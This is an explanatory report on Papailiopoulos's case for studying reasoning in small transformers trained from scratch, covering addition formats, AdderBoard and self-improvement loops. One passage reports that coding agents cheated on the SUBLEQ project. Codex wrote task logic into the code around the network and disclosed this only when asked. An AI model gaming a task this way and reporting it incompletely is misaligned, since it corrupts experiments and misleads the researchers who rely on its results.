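# Dimitris Papailiopoulos's case for studying reasoning in small transformers trained from scratch

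## The argument and the terms it uses

Dimitris Papailiopoulos is a machine learning researcher who trains very small language models, from random starting values, on tasks such as addition to study how language models learn to reason. Microsoft lists him as a principal researcher in its AI Frontiers lab. The University of Wisconsin–Madison lists him as an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering, on leave from autumn 2025 to spring 2026. He received his doctorate from the University of Texas at Austin in 2014, and in 2018 he co-founded MLSys, a conference on machine learning and computer systems.

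Papailiopoulos turned to language models in 2022. In his essay *Can You Train a Computer?* (2026), he recalls that he had just won tenure and was tired of proving convergence bounds, guarantees about how fast a training procedure settles. He typed an odd mixture of MATLAB and Python code into GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model, along with some riddles he had made up, and it got many of them right. A few weeks later he told his research group to stop its current work and switch to the kind of network behind GPT-3.

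It is hard to find out why a model like GPT-3 can do such things, because so much went into it. Papailiopoulos instead builds the simplest system in which the question still makes sense and experiments on that. His reasons are spread across the essay, the abstract of a 2025 talk and papers with co-authors, and other people wrote some of the clearest statements of them.

### Terms

A transformer is the neural network design behind today's language models. It takes in a sequence of tokens, which are units of text (in these experiments, usually single characters or digits), and gives a probability for each possible next token. Its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, determine those probabilities.

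Suppose the training text contains the line 1+2=3. After the characters 1+2= the network assigns some probability *p* to the character 3. The loss, which training reduces, is −log *p*. It is zero when *p* is 1 and grows as *p* falls. Gradient descent then changes every parameter slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many lines. Nothing in this procedure is specific to arithmetic, so people were surprised that models trained this way on ordinary text could add at all.

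A model trained from scratch starts with random parameters. Much research on reasoning starts instead with a pretrained model, which has already been trained on a vast amount of text. A frontier model is one of the most capable large language models at a given time. Emergence is the often abrupt appearance of an ability as data, model size or training increases. An ablation is an experiment that changes or removes one factor and holds the rest fixed to measure its effect.

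Chain of thought means the intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer, such as the carries in a sum. Length generalization means solving problems longer than any in the training data, such as 20-digit sums after training on sums of up to 10 digits. Self-improvement means training a model, in repeated rounds, on its own answers to slightly harder problems. Carry-over is the question of whether a finding in small models also holds in large ones.

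### The premises and who states them

Put in order, the argument has five steps, the last of them a conclusion from the other four:

1. In a frontier model the data, the architecture and the scale vary together, and outsiders do not know most of the training data, so they cannot isolate the cause of an ability.
2. A small model trained from scratch on generated data removes these confounds.
3. Some abilities and failures of large models also appear in small ones.
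4. Each training run is cheap enough to repeat under many conditions.
5. A lab with little computing power can therefore find causes in small models, and make predictions to test in large ones.

A confound is a factor that changes along with the one under study, so an observer cannot tell which one produced the effect. Nayoung Lee, a co-author at Wisconsin, gives the clearest statement of the complaint about confounds in large models and of the remedy. Her slides on their joint work list three reasons why emergence is hard to untangle: too much data, too many models, and too many parameters. She proposes choosing the simplest setting, addition, and then ablating repeatedly.

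*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2023), with Papailiopoulos as last author, makes the same point in drier terms. It says that separating the factors behind emergent abilities "remains challenging due to the data complexity and the variety of tasks examined". The factors it refers to are the format and amount of data, model size, pretraining and prompting style. The paper does not criticize developers for keeping training data secret, so that part of premise 1 is a reconstruction, though a cautious one.

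He gives an example of a simple setting in his own essay. He wanted to know whether a transformer could learn to be a computer, so he looked for the simplest programming language he could understand and chose SUBLEQ, which has a single instruction. The instruction takes three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*, subtracts the contents of memory cell *a* from the contents of cell *b*, and stores the result in *b*. If the result is zero or less, the program jumps to instruction *c*; otherwise it continues to the next one. With enough memory, this instruction is sufficient to write any program. An ordinary SUBLEQ interpreter can generate unlimited correct examples, each a pair of memory states before and after one step, so the experimenter needs no outside data and knows exactly what the training set contains.

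In 2026 Papailiopoulos and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, trained a transformer of 4.9 million parameters on such pairs. The miniature machine has 32 memory cells, each holding a number from −128 to 127. The network trained only on single steps, but when its output was repeatedly fed back in as input, it ran programs for Fibonacci numbers, multiplication, division and square roots, and got more than 99.5 percent of about 800 test runs right. The longest correct run took 61 steps. Researchers can rarely tell whether a frontier model has memorized the programs it runs. This network's training data included single steps from multiplication programs, but no program run from start to finish.

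Knowing the task completely also revealed that a high accuracy score was misleading. The network handles a row of 33 tokens, and one step changes only two of them, so a network that merely copies its input gets 31 of 33 right, or about 94 percent, without learning anything about SUBLEQ. Counting errors on the changed tokens a hundred times more heavily fixed the problem.

Small models let an experimenter change one thing and hold everything else fixed, but not every comparison Papailiopoulos reports is controlled this way. He also reports that width matters more than depth, because a wide network of 6 layers did far better than a narrow one of 12. The wide network had 4.9 million parameters and the narrow one 2.4 million, so they differed in total size as well as shape.

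### Evidence from outside his group

Webb and Ramapuram (2026), two researchers at Apple, have made the case about confounds more directly than Papailiopoulos has, and with an experiment. *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* presents Cadmus, which consists of a toy computer with 65 instructions, a generator of programs for it, and a 280-million-parameter transformer trained from scratch on 80 million of those programs. Every training program is "true", meaning that it ends by producing true values. For example, `34+7=.` is true because it puts 3 and 4 on a stack, adds them and compares the result with 7. The program `34+8=.` is false, so the generator leaves it out.

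Webb and Ramapuram tested the small Cadmus model and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of 2025, on programs that compute two numbers and compare them. Cadmus got 100 percent right and GPT-5 got 95 percent. The gap means little, because Cadmus had trained on millions of programs in this notation, while GPT-5 had only a written description of it and was subject to a limit on output length.

In their next test, they gave the symbols new meanings, some of them contrary to the usual ones (the character 9, for instance, stood for 6), and explained these meanings in the instructions. GPT-5's answers became useless, even when it was allowed a longer output. Webb and Ramapuram conclude that GPT-5 carries over associations between symbols and meanings from its training, and that an experimenter can neither see nor remove these associations. A network trained from scratch has no earlier associations, so the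 character 9 means only what the experiment's training data make it mean.

The same control let them find a weakness in their model. Its accuracy averaged 46 percent on pairs of equal numbers outside the range it had trained on. They knew the exact limits of that range because they had generated all the training data.

Premise 3 is that a small model resembles a large one in the ways that matter, and none of this shows that it does. Papailiopoulos (2025) addresses this premise himself in the abstract of *Self-Improving Transformers*, a January 2025 talk in Wisconsin's SILO seminar series. He states that large language models struggle with problems much harder than those they trained on. He adds that the limitation shows up even in arithmetic, string manipulation and maze solving, where transformers learn shortcuts instead of the underlying algorithm. He tried the talk's remedy, self-improvement,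 on small transformers.

The claim is that large and small models share a failure, but that failure may have a different cause in each. A large model might fail on long sums because its tokens split numbers into uneven chunks, while a small model that handles one digit at a time fails for some other reason. An experimenter who fixed the small model would then have learned nothing about the large one. The argument requires the causes to match, and only experiments on large models can show whether they do.

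### What a run costs

The claim about compute comes from the joint paper. Lee and colleagues chose NanoGPT, a lightweight public implementation of the GPT design with about 10.6 million parameters, mainly because they could train it from random parameters under many settings. Lee advertises fifty pages of ablations in the slides. Papailiopoulos has since turned to far smaller models with AdderBoard, a public contest he maintains for the smallest transformer that can add two 10-digit numbers.

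A rule of thumb gives a sense of the sums involved. Training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter per token: two to compute the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the parameter should change. A model of 10 million parameters that trains on 1 billion tokens therefore needs

6 × 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁶ operations.

A processor that manages 10¹⁴ operations a second finishes in ten minutes. This figure is illustrative, and real runs would take longer because networks this small leave much of a modern processor idle. At ten minutes a run, an experimenter could try a hundred conditions, with five random starts for each to separate real effects from luck, in about three and a half days on one processor.

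*MobileLLM-R1* describes a reasoning model that the industry regards as small, with 950 million parameters pretrained on 4.2 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its pretraining takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations, 400,000 times as many as the NanoGPT run, and would take the same processor more than seven years. Frontier models are much larger, and the paper presents 4.2 trillion tokens as a reduction from the usual corpora of more than 10 trillion. The gap between a NanoGPT run and a frontier run is therefore even wider, which makes it impractical to repeat a frontier run five hundred times to see which ingredient mattered.

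Cadmus falls between these extremes. Its model is about 26 times the size of NanoGPT, and Webb and Ramapuram trained it for less than $200 on eight H100s, which are Nvidia processors built for data centres.

### Who can afford the argument

Premise 5 is that a lab with little computing power can do work that matters for large models. It seems to follow easily from the low cost of small models. Papailiopoulos does not state it outright in the essay, the talk abstract or the joint paper. This report infers it from how he works, since the SUBLEQ transformer runs on his laptop.

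The nearest he comes is a remark about human effort, which the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted on his blog on 17 February. Papailiopoulos used to explore a new idea by putting something together clumsily himself, or by asking a student to run something short. Now, he says, a first answer comes back "basically for free, in terms of human effort", and needs only himself, Claude Code and "a few days of GPU time". He is excited about saving people's hours and takes the GPU time for granted.

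The SUBLEQ project partly supports his argument. One of his students had tried to train such a transformer about two years earlier and gave up after a couple of weeks. He now thinks the obstacle was mostly tedium, which does not stop an agent. The agents also failed at first, and then they cheated. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote parts of the SUBLEQ logic into the program code around the network, so the network no longer had to learn them. The run with Claude Code succeeded after Papailiopoulos stepped in several times. His most useful suggestion was to encode numbers as bytes, which cut the vocabulary from about 65,000 tokens to 256. The method's whole appeal is control, but if an agent quietly changes the experiment, the experimenter no longer knows what caused the result, however little the run cost. Papailiopoulos found the shortcuts by asking the agents, which admitted to them.

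Premise 5 also ends with a test in large models, which requires access to a large model but not necessarily training one. Aditi Raghunathan of Carnegie Mellon University, who argues for deliberately simplified settings in a talk abstract on a workshop's *Confirmed Speakers* page, gives an example. Her group used stylized models to work out how too much pretraining could make a model worse at learning new tasks afterwards. They then checked this on OLMo-1B, an openly released model, and found that the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse after further training than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. A university group can run that kind of check, though OLMo-1B is much smaller than a frontier model.

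Papailiopoulos works at Microsoft, which can pay for large experiments, yet he still trains tiny transformers. This suggests that he values them for the control they give, and not just because they are what he can afford. The evidence is weak, since he describes the SUBLEQ transformer as a side project. His job also has no bearing on whether findings from small models carry over to large ones. Nor does it undercut the claim about cost, since the 2023 addition paper lists only university affiliations, at Wisconsin and Princeton. A corporate job could help with the tests in large models, the one step of the argument that a cheap run cannot supply.

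## What the addition experiments isolate

The 2023 addition paper is the most thorough use of the method. Lee and colleagues used one network, the six-layer NanoGPT, and one main task, adding two numbers of up to three digits. They varied the training text, mostly one feature at a time, and tested each network on 10,000 sums not in its training data.

Even the choice of training sums affected accuracy. Numbers drawn at random below 1,000 mostly have three digits, so a random sample contains few short sums. The standard training set therefore has all 100 one-digit sums, 900 two-digit sums and 9,000 three-digit sums, with equal numbers of sums that need zero, one, two and three carries. Balancing by length alone raised accuracy on two-digit sums from 96.2 to 99.7 percent.

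### Four ways to write a sum

The layout of the answer had a much larger effect. Lee and colleagues compared four formats:

| Format | What follows 128+367= | Tokens per example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 495 | 13 | 85 to 88 percent with 10,000 examples |
| Reversed | 594 | 15 | jumps to near 100 percent between 1,000 and 4,000 examples |
| Short steps | the digit and carry for each column, then 495 | 64 | 100 percent with 2,000 examples |
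| Detailed steps | the full working for each column, then 495 | 281 | 100 percent with 1,000 examples |

In the plain format, the network has to write the 4 of 495 first. The hundreds column gives 1 + 3 = 4, but that is right only if the tens column produces no carry, which may in turn depend on the units. For example, 121 + 377 is 498, while 128 + 377 is 505, so changing the last digit of an input can change the first digit of the answer. Lee and colleagues prove that any procedure that writes the highest digit first needs every digit of both numbers before it starts.

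In the reversed format the network writes 5, then 9, then 4, as a child does on paper:

- 8 + 7 + 0 = 15: write 5, carry 1
- 2 + 6 + 1 = 9: write 9, carry 0
- 1 + 3 + 0 = 4: write 4

Each step adds two digits, *a* and *b*, and a carry, *k*. The digit to write is (*a* + *b* + *k*) mod 10, and the next carry is 1 if the total is 10 or more. This rule has only 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 possible inputs and is the same in every column. The reversed line does not include the carry, so the network must infer it from the digits already there.

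A test with deliberate mistakes suggests that the network learns something like this rule. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of an answer with random wrong ones and had the network write the third. After training on reversed sums, the network was never off by more than 1, as expected if it added the right pair of digits and at worst got the carry wrong. After training on plain sums, it came within 1 only 62 percent of the time, even though the third digit was then the units digit, which needs no carry.

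The main comparison between plain and reversed sums, however, changes more than the digit order. Lee and colleagues also put a dollar sign at each end of the reversed lines but not the plain ones. Their appendix shows that adding the dollar signs to plain addition raises accuracy from 88.17 to 97.76 percent at 10,000 examples, most of the way to the reversed format's 99.97. When both formats have dollar signs, the network still learns the reversed one from fewer examples, and this is the main effect of digit order. The main chart therefore overstates how much the order matters, which one more run that took little compute was enough to show.

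Worked steps further reduce the number of examples the network needs, provided the steps are correct and easy. When Lee and colleagues filled the short steps with random digits and carries, the network needed more examples but still reached full accuracy, so it had learned to do without correct steps. For subtraction, they tried two layouts of detailed steps. One subtracts column by column and corrects the sign at the end, while the other first compares the two numbers and swaps them if the second is larger. The network did considerably worse with the compare-first layout, and most of its errors came from misjudging which number was larger. Detailed steps helped little for sines and square roots, where the steps themselves involve powers or division.

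The steps also add tokens. A thousand detailed examples come to 281,000 tokens and 2,000 short ones to 128,000, while 5,000 reversed examples come to 75,000. After training, the network still generates 258 tokens for every sum it answers in the detailed format, compared with 6 in the reversed one. The most efficient format depends on whether examples or computing time is scarce.

### Why accuracy jumps

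With reversed sums, the network goes from being unable to add to adding almost perfectly within a few thousand examples. Lee and colleagues explain this with the addition table, which has *i* + *j* in row *i*, column *j*, for *i* and *j* from 1 to *n*. It is the sum of two simpler tables, one with the list 1 to *n* as every column and the other with that list as every row. Each of these has rank 1, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row, so the addition table has rank 2 whatever its size. Filling in a low-rank table from some of its entries is a well-studied problem called matrix completion.

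Suppose a solver knows that every entry is a row value plus a column value, but not what the values are. A 100 × 100 table has 100 of each. One of the 200 is redundant, because adding 1 to every row value and subtracting 1 from every column value changes nothing. That leaves 199 unknowns, and the 199 entries in the first row and first column settle them all:

*M*(*i*, *j*) = *M*(*i*, 1) + *M*(1, *j*) − *M*(1, 1).

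A solver that knows only that the rank is 2 faces more unknowns, 2 × (100 + 100 − 2) = 396.

Training examples are drawn at random rather than carefully placed. With 199 random entries, about 27 of the 200 rows and columns will contain no known entry, and no method can fill those in. Reaching every row and column takes many more random entries, but once they are all reached, the known entries link up and the rest of the table can quickly be filled in, so accuracy would jump. When Lee and colleagues gave random entries of the 100 × 100 table to a completion algorithm and to NanoGPT, both began to get nearly everything right at about 1,500 of the 10,000 entries.

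The match is striking, but the algorithm printed in the appendix is odd. It fills a gap by making the determinant of a 2 × 2 block zero, which is the rule for rank 1. Given 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and 2 + 1 = 3, it would put 2 + 2 at 4.5. It also counts a run as successful once every gap is filled, even if the values are wrong. The threshold therefore marks when the known entries are connected enough to fill every gap, which is still the relevant event, and not when an algorithm has learned to add.

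Lee and colleagues also removed 500 numbers from the training data, which left their rows and columns in the addition table empty. Matrix completion can't fill in an empty row or column, yet the network trained on reversed sums got 100 percent on sums involving the missing numbers. The network works on digits, and all the digits appeared elsewhere in its training data. With the detailed format, the network learned to add the thousand numbers below 1,000 from 1,000 examples. No completion method could do this from the sums alone, because the table has 1,999 unknowns. In their conference poster, Lee and colleagues say that matrix completion "partially explains" the jump. Even that may overstate its role, since a network that works on digits is not filling in this table at all, and the shared threshold of 1,500 could be a coincidence.

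The network doesn't quite learn column addition either. When Lee and colleagues kept the digit 5 out of the units place during training, the network trained on reversed sums got only 66 percent of sums with a 5 there right, even though 5s had appeared in the other columns. A person who knew the rule would have done as well on those sums as on any others. The network also failed on numbers longer than those in its training data. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2024) studied a different network, a one-layer transformer, and found that it splits addition into parallel streams for individual digits and uses different algorithms in different positions. If NanoGPT does something similar, that would explain why what it learns about a digit in one column carries over only partly to another.

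The number of examples needed also depends on the architecture, which Lee and colleagues held fixed in their main comparisons. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) describes networks trained on 4,000 of the million possible three-digit sums, or 0.4 percent. Of the methods tested, only a network with a different attention mask, the setting that determines which tokens can draw on which others, generalized from so few examples. These networks produce the whole answer at once, so they could not benefit from reversed digits the way NanoGPT does.

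### Sums mixed with Shakespeare

Large language models are trained on ordinary text with arithmetic scattered through it. To imitate this, Lee and colleagues inserted sums between stretches of dialogue from Shakespeare's plays, about 1.1 million characters. With 40,000 plain sums in the mixture, the network added almost perfectly as long as the prompt began with a few solved sums.

The solved sums in the prompt seem to work mainly as a cue that arithmetic comes next. In a network trained on addition alone, wrong sums helped almost as much as right ones, while a passage of text before the question made the network perform worse. The network trained on the mixture still added well after such a passage if its training data included enough sums, presumably because many of them came straight after dialogue. The same ability can therefore look weak or strong depending on what precedes the question,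 so comparisons between models also need to hold the preceding text fixed.

### AdderBoard

Addition needs far fewer parameters than NanoGPT's 10.6 million. In February 2026, Papailiopoulos asked both Claude Code and Codex to train the smallest possible transformer that adds two 10-digit numbers with at least 99 percent accuracy. Claude Code produced a model with 6,080 parameters, and Codex produced one with 1,644. The AdderBoard contest grew out of that prompt.

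An entry must use self-attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions, and must generate its answer one token at a time. The surrounding code must be generic enough to run other weights on another task, which rules out the trick Codex tried in the SUBLEQ project. The board lists trained models, whose weights come from a general learning algorithm, separately from hand-coded models, whose creators worked out the weights themselves.

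By April 2026 the records on the board were 62 parameters for trained models and 10 for hand-coded ones. Elsewhere, *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev and Claude, 2026) reports a smaller trained model, with 57 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported one with 5, which an AI agent had designed in eight minutes for $1.05. Both models got all 10,010 test sums right.

A hand-coded model proves that a network of that design can represent addition, but not that training would ever find the weights. The 36-parameter entry by a contestant called alexlitz is an example. *Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* explains that the entry's attention weights fall by a factor of ten from one digit to the next, so a weighted average of the digits amounts to the number itself. The network then holds the remaining sum as a single value and extracts one digit at a time. This requires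 64-bit arithmetic, which hardly anyone trains with, and output scores so large that the essay's author doubts a transformer could feasibly learn the method.

The best evidence on what training can find comes from changing the curriculum, the choice and order of training examples. Long chains of carries, as in 9999999999 + 1, are very rare in random sums. With a curriculum in which 30 percent of the examples were heavy on carries, only about one in ten random starts of a 75-parameter model learned to add. Zarechnev and Claude raised the share to 80 percent early in training, then reduced it on a fixed schedule, and all three random starts of a 74-parameter model succeeded. Three starts is a small sample, but the two networks are nearly identical, so weights that could add almost certainly existed even when training failed to find them.

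Their models also learn abruptly. For thousands of steps they get 50 to 70 percent of individual digits right but almost no complete sums, and then accuracy on complete sums rises from 0 to over 90 percent within a few thousand steps. Scoring only complete sums exaggerates the jump. If errors were independent, 70 percent accuracy per digit would give 0.7¹¹, or about 2 percent, on 11-digit answers, while 99 percent per digit would give about 90 percent.

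### Where the records mislead

The gap between the two lists is a poor measure of how many extra parameters learning requires, because each record is only the smallest model found so far and the models have different architectures. Zarechnev and Claude divide their 57 parameters by the 40 of a hand-coded model and get an overhead of 1.43. Using the board's 10-parameter model instead gives 5.7, and using Ganesan's gives 11.4, eight times the original figure, with no change in training. A proper measurement would use one architecture and count how often training finds weights known to exist in it.

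The parameter counts are disputable. The 36-parameter model has 95 nonzero weights, but the lower figure leaves out those in identity matrices, which copy their input unchanged. The essay's author estimates that small redesigns and a looser definition could bring the count to about 12. AdderBoard does not count fixed position codes, while a spin-off contest described in Paradigm's *About the Addition Competition* also counts frozen parameters and most stored constants. In their next session, Ganesan's agents reduced the nominal count to 1 by rewriting four weights as constants in the Python code, though a strict count was still 5.

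The parameter count leaves out design choices that can provide much of the solution. Papailiopoulos divides addition into lining up the digits, adding each pair and passing on the carry. In the 57-parameter model, corresponding digits of the two inputs and the answer share the same fixed position code, so the designers had done much of the lining up before training began. Liu, in *181-parameter transformer-like models for 10-digit addition*, went further and replaced attention with a convolution, which combines neighbouring positions. This suits addition so well that Liu says the construction may be "a bit cheating". It would not qualify for the board because it lacks self-attention.

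Liu also points out a weakness in the 99 percent threshold. A model that looks only at the current column and the two below it misses carries that travel further, and Liu puts its accuracy at 99.5 percent. That figure fits individual digits, but a 10-digit sum has about eight places where the error can occur, so accuracy on whole sums would be nearer 96 percent, below the threshold. A model that looked one column further back would get about 99.7 percent of sums right, and could pass without having learned to handle carries of every length. Most of the leading entries score 100 percent on a test that includes long carry chains, so they are probably not using this shortcut.

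The board also shows that findings about small models can quickly become outdated. Papailiopoulos notes a sharp drop in accuracy at about 800 parameters, which several researchers ran into independently, but trained models have since shrunk to less than a tenth of that size. Zarechnev and Claude found that making all the normalization layers, which rescale the numbers inside the network, share one set of weights cut accuracy to 61.5 percent at 170 parameters but did no harm at 74. The smaller network was also narrower and had one attention head instead of two, so its size may not be the reason. They retested every such choice each time they shrank the model, which was practical because the final one trains in about five minutes on a single processor.

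## From short problems to longer ones

NanoGPT learned to add only numbers of the lengths it trained on. In the 2023 addition paper, Lee and colleagues trained it on sums of up to seven digits, and it could not add eight-digit numbers. They also removed every sum with a two-digit number from the usual training set, which left 7,655 sums of one-digit and three-digit numbers. After training on these sums with the digits of each answer reversed, the network could add three-digit numbers but not four-digit numbers. It also failed at two-digit sums, which are easier than three-digit sums.

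The steps a network writes out can show where it goes wrong on longer problems. Lee and colleagues gave 8465+3541 to a network trained on detailed steps for adding numbers of up to three digits. It copied the numbers as 846 and 351, wrote that each had three digits, and correctly added them to get 1197, instead of the right answer, 12006. When they supplied all the steps, so that the network only had to copy out the result, it wrote 1206, again one digit short.

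Someone who knows column addition can add numbers of any length, because the rule for each column doesn't depend on the number of columns. Distinguishing that person from a system that has fitted each length separately requires a test at an unfamiliar length. Lee and colleagues conclude that their network had learned a mapping tied to the lengths in its training data. The architecture may be partly responsible. NanoGPT marks each token with its absolute position, and Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* that this prevents a network from handling sequences longer than those it trained on. That would not explain the failure on two-digit sums, which are shorter.

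One remedy is to change the position codes. *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings* (2024) describes a transformer that gives each digit a code for its place in its number. After training on 20-digit sums for a day on a single processor, it got up to 99 percent of 100-digit sums right. Papailiopoulos and his co-authors wanted a method that leaves the standard transformer unchanged, because it is unclear how well fixes designed for arithmetic would work in a general-purpose model.

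### Training on its own answers

A network trained on sums of up to *n* digits sometimes gets sums of *n* + 1 digits right. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, use that small margin over and over:

1. Train the network on easy problems with correct answers.
2. Generate slightly harder problems and have the network answer them.
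3. Where necessary, filter out answers that look wrong, without consulting the correct ones.
4. Add the remaining answers to the training data and train again.
5. Go back to step 2 with harder problems.

The network has six layers, 14 million parameters and no position codes. For reversed addition, which here reverses the inputs as well as the answer, it first trained on 2 million correct sums of up to 16 digits. Each round then added 50,000 sums that were one digit longer, answered by the network itself. Half of each round's training examples came from the newest batch and the rest from earlier ones, including the original correct sums. Getting from 16 digits to 100 takes 84 rounds.

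| Task | Correct answers given for | Step per round | Filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 1 to 16 digits | 1 digit | none | near-perfect at 100 digits |
| Copying or reversing a string | 1 to 10 characters | 1 character | none | perfect beyond 120 characters after about 100 rounds |
| Ordinary addition | 1 to 10 digits | 1 digit | length | above 98 percent up to 70 digits after 60 rounds |
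| Multiplication with written steps | up to 5 × 5 digits | 1 digit in one number | length and vote | near-perfect up to 9 × 9 digits after 31 rounds |
| Mazes with longer paths | up to 9 moves | 1 move | vote | paths of up to 30 moves |

The paper's abstract describes the addition result as going from 10 digits to 100, but the run that reached 100 started from 16.

In a maze with a fixed number of nodes, a longer path gives the network more links to follow but fewer chances to take a wrong turn. The program that generates the mazes first lays out a path of the required length and then attaches the leftover nodes as side branches. In a maze of 30 nodes, a path of 9 moves leaves 20 nodes for side branches. A path of 29 moves leaves none, so the maze is a single corridor.

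### Filtering without the right answers

On problems longer than those it trained on, the network tends to drop digits or steps, so wrong answers are often too short. The length filter discards any answer that is shorter than the longest in its batch by more than a set margin. That suits addition, because the sum of two *n*-digit numbers always has *n* or *n* + 1 digits. Without the filter, ordinary addition collapsed within ten rounds. The filter can't catch a wrong digit in an answer of the right length.

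The other filter is a vote among several networks. For multiplication, Lee and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts and kept an answer only if at least four gave it. For mazes, they used three networks and required all of them to agree.

Suppose five networks are each right 90 percent of the time and make their mistakes independently. The chance that at least three are right is

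10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.991.

A simple majority is therefore right 99.1 percent of the time. The stricter four-out-of-five rule keeps the right answer to about 92 percent of the problems and a wrong answer to fewer than one in 2,000, since four networks would have to make the same mistake.

But networks with the same design and similar training data are unlikely to make fully independent errors. If all five made the same mistakes on 10 percent of problems, the majority would be right 90 percent of the time, no better than a single network. If half of each network's errors were shared and the other half independent, the majority would be right about 95 percent of the time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) gives a formula in which the benefit of voting shrinks to nothing as errors become perfectly correlated.

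The multiplication results suggest that the networks share some mistakes. On products of a five-digit and a six-digit number, they were right 31 percent of the time on average, while 93.3 percent of the answers that passed the vote were right. The other 6.7 percent were wrong answers that at least four networks had written identically, including the working, and independent mistakes would almost never match over so many digits.

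Lee and colleagues also checked whether the benefit came just from more data. A single network given five times as many unfiltered answers did worse than one given fewer. Five networks that voted but trained on the same answers did worse on longer problems than five that each generated their own, presumably because the shared answers had made the networks too alike.

### When wrong answers build up

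Each round's mistakes become training data for the next, so the network's accuracy falls as the problems get longer and can eventually crash. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Even if each round kept 99 percent of the previous round's accuracy, only 43 percent of the original accuracy would be left after 84 rounds.

The kind of error matters as well as the number. When Lee and colleagues replaced 80 percent of the answers to 19-digit sums with random numbers of the right length, the network still added well. The network's own answers did more damage than random ones at a similar accuracy. Its typical errors, dropped digits and digits off by one, form a pattern that a network can learn, whereas random numbers do not. Its mistakes also persisted, and its accuracy on sums it had once got wrong fell further in later rounds. Overall, though, it tolerated more planted errors after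 20 rounds than after 5.

The method also fails if the problems get harder too quickly. Going straight from 5 × 5 to 6 × 6 multiplication gave poor results, so Lee and colleagues lengthened one number at a time. Later rounds can take bigger steps because the network becomes able to solve problems further beyond its training range. A faster schedule reached 10 × 10 multiplication in 19 rounds instead of 41. For addition and copying, however, they set the faster schedule by checking the network's accuracy against correct answers, which nobody would have for unsolved problems.

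Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) show in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that such a loop can work, at least in a simplified case. They analyse a one-layer transformer that follows a changing state through a list of operations and writes down each intermediate state. They prove that training the model on its own answers at one length lets it solve problems twice as long, up to a maximum length. Nine such rounds would take it from 2 operations to 1,024.

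Papailiopoulos calls self-improvement "general-purpose" in the SILO abstract. The term fits the transformer, which needs no changes, but people still have to generate the problems, rank them by difficulty, choose the data format and devise a filter. Sums are easy to rank by counting digits, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty has no settled definition in mathematics or natural language. The format can determine whether the method works at all. Without written steps, a network trained on multiplication does so badly beyond its training range that the loop has nothing to build on.

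### Borrowing length from another task

A network can also handle longer problems without training on its own answers, if it learns a related task at the same time. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, with Papailiopoulos as last author, trained six-layer transformers from scratch on a main task with short problems and one or two helper tasks with longer ones:

| Main task | Longest in training | Helper task | Longest in training |
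|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | digit sums without carries, and carries alone | 32 digits |
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | reversed subtraction | 32 digits |
| Reversed addition | 8 digits | multiplication by a three-digit number, with steps | 16 digits |
| Copying a string | 16 characters | finding what follows a repeated fragment | 32 characters |
| Reversing a string and switching its case | 16 characters | reversing alone, and switching case alone | 32 characters |
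| Tracing a search through a maze, dead ends included | 32 nodes | finding the shortest path | 64 nodes |

Networks trained on the main task alone failed on longer problems. When networks were also trained on a helper task, the best runs often solved main-task problems about as long as those in the helper task.

The first pair is less surprising than it looks, because the helpers supply nearly all of addition at 32 digits and the network only has to combine them. For example, in 467 + 385 = 852, with the digits reversed, the sums without carries are 2, 4 and 7, and the carries coming into each column are 0, 1 and 1. Adding the two lists gives 2, 5 and 8, the reversed answer. Subtraction and the maze tasks are better evidence of transfer, because their answers don't add up to the main task's answer in this way.

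Training on a helper task with longer inputs is not enough by itself to improve the main task on longer problems. Addition did not improve beyond its training range when the helper task was to copy the first number of a longer sum. String copying also did not improve when Cai and colleagues paired it with reversal.

The effect is limited and erratic. Cai and colleagues varied the training lengths from 4 to 256 digits and found the best transfer when the helper's length was between half and twice the main task's. With the usual lengths of 16 and 32, accuracy stayed low on sums beyond 32 digits. Five random starts on identical data gave noticeably different results, and accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits fluctuated even within one run, so a single run could easily have been misleading. Repeating runs was practical because each took at most two hours on a machine with two consumer graphics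 cards. The whole study took about 300 hours.

To test whether the tasks rely on the same parts of the network, Cai and colleagues disabled each of its 36 attention heads in turn and measured how much performance on each task dropped. Related tasks generally depended on more of the same heads when transfer was strongest during training, and the copying control did not show this pattern. This is a correlation, so shared heads may accompany transfer without causing it.

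### Do the networks learn an algorithm?

In the SILO abstract, Papailiopoulos claims that careful self-supervision lets small transformers "learn multi step algorithms". Near-perfect accuracy on 100-digit addition supports this claim, because there are about 10²⁰⁰ pairs of 100-digit numbers, too many for the network to have memorized their sums.

By the time the loop reaches 100-digit sums, the network has trained on its own answers at every length between 16 and 100 digits. A person who had learned the rule at 16 digits would not need that practice, so the loop may only have extended the range of lengths the network has fitted, one digit at a time. The growing margin counts against this reading, because a network that had only fitted each new length should not get better at lengths it has not seen.

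Long chains of carries, which random sums seldom contain, are a stricter test. Lee and colleagues started with sums of up to 10 digits, ran ten rounds, and then tested 20-digit sums chosen for their carries. The network that worked in reverse stayed nearly perfect even when the carry ran through all 20 digits, a case that was not in its training data. The accuracy of the network that wrote answers in the ordinary order fell to 80 percent. The reverse network's result is good evidence that it learned a general carry rule, though only at 20 digits.

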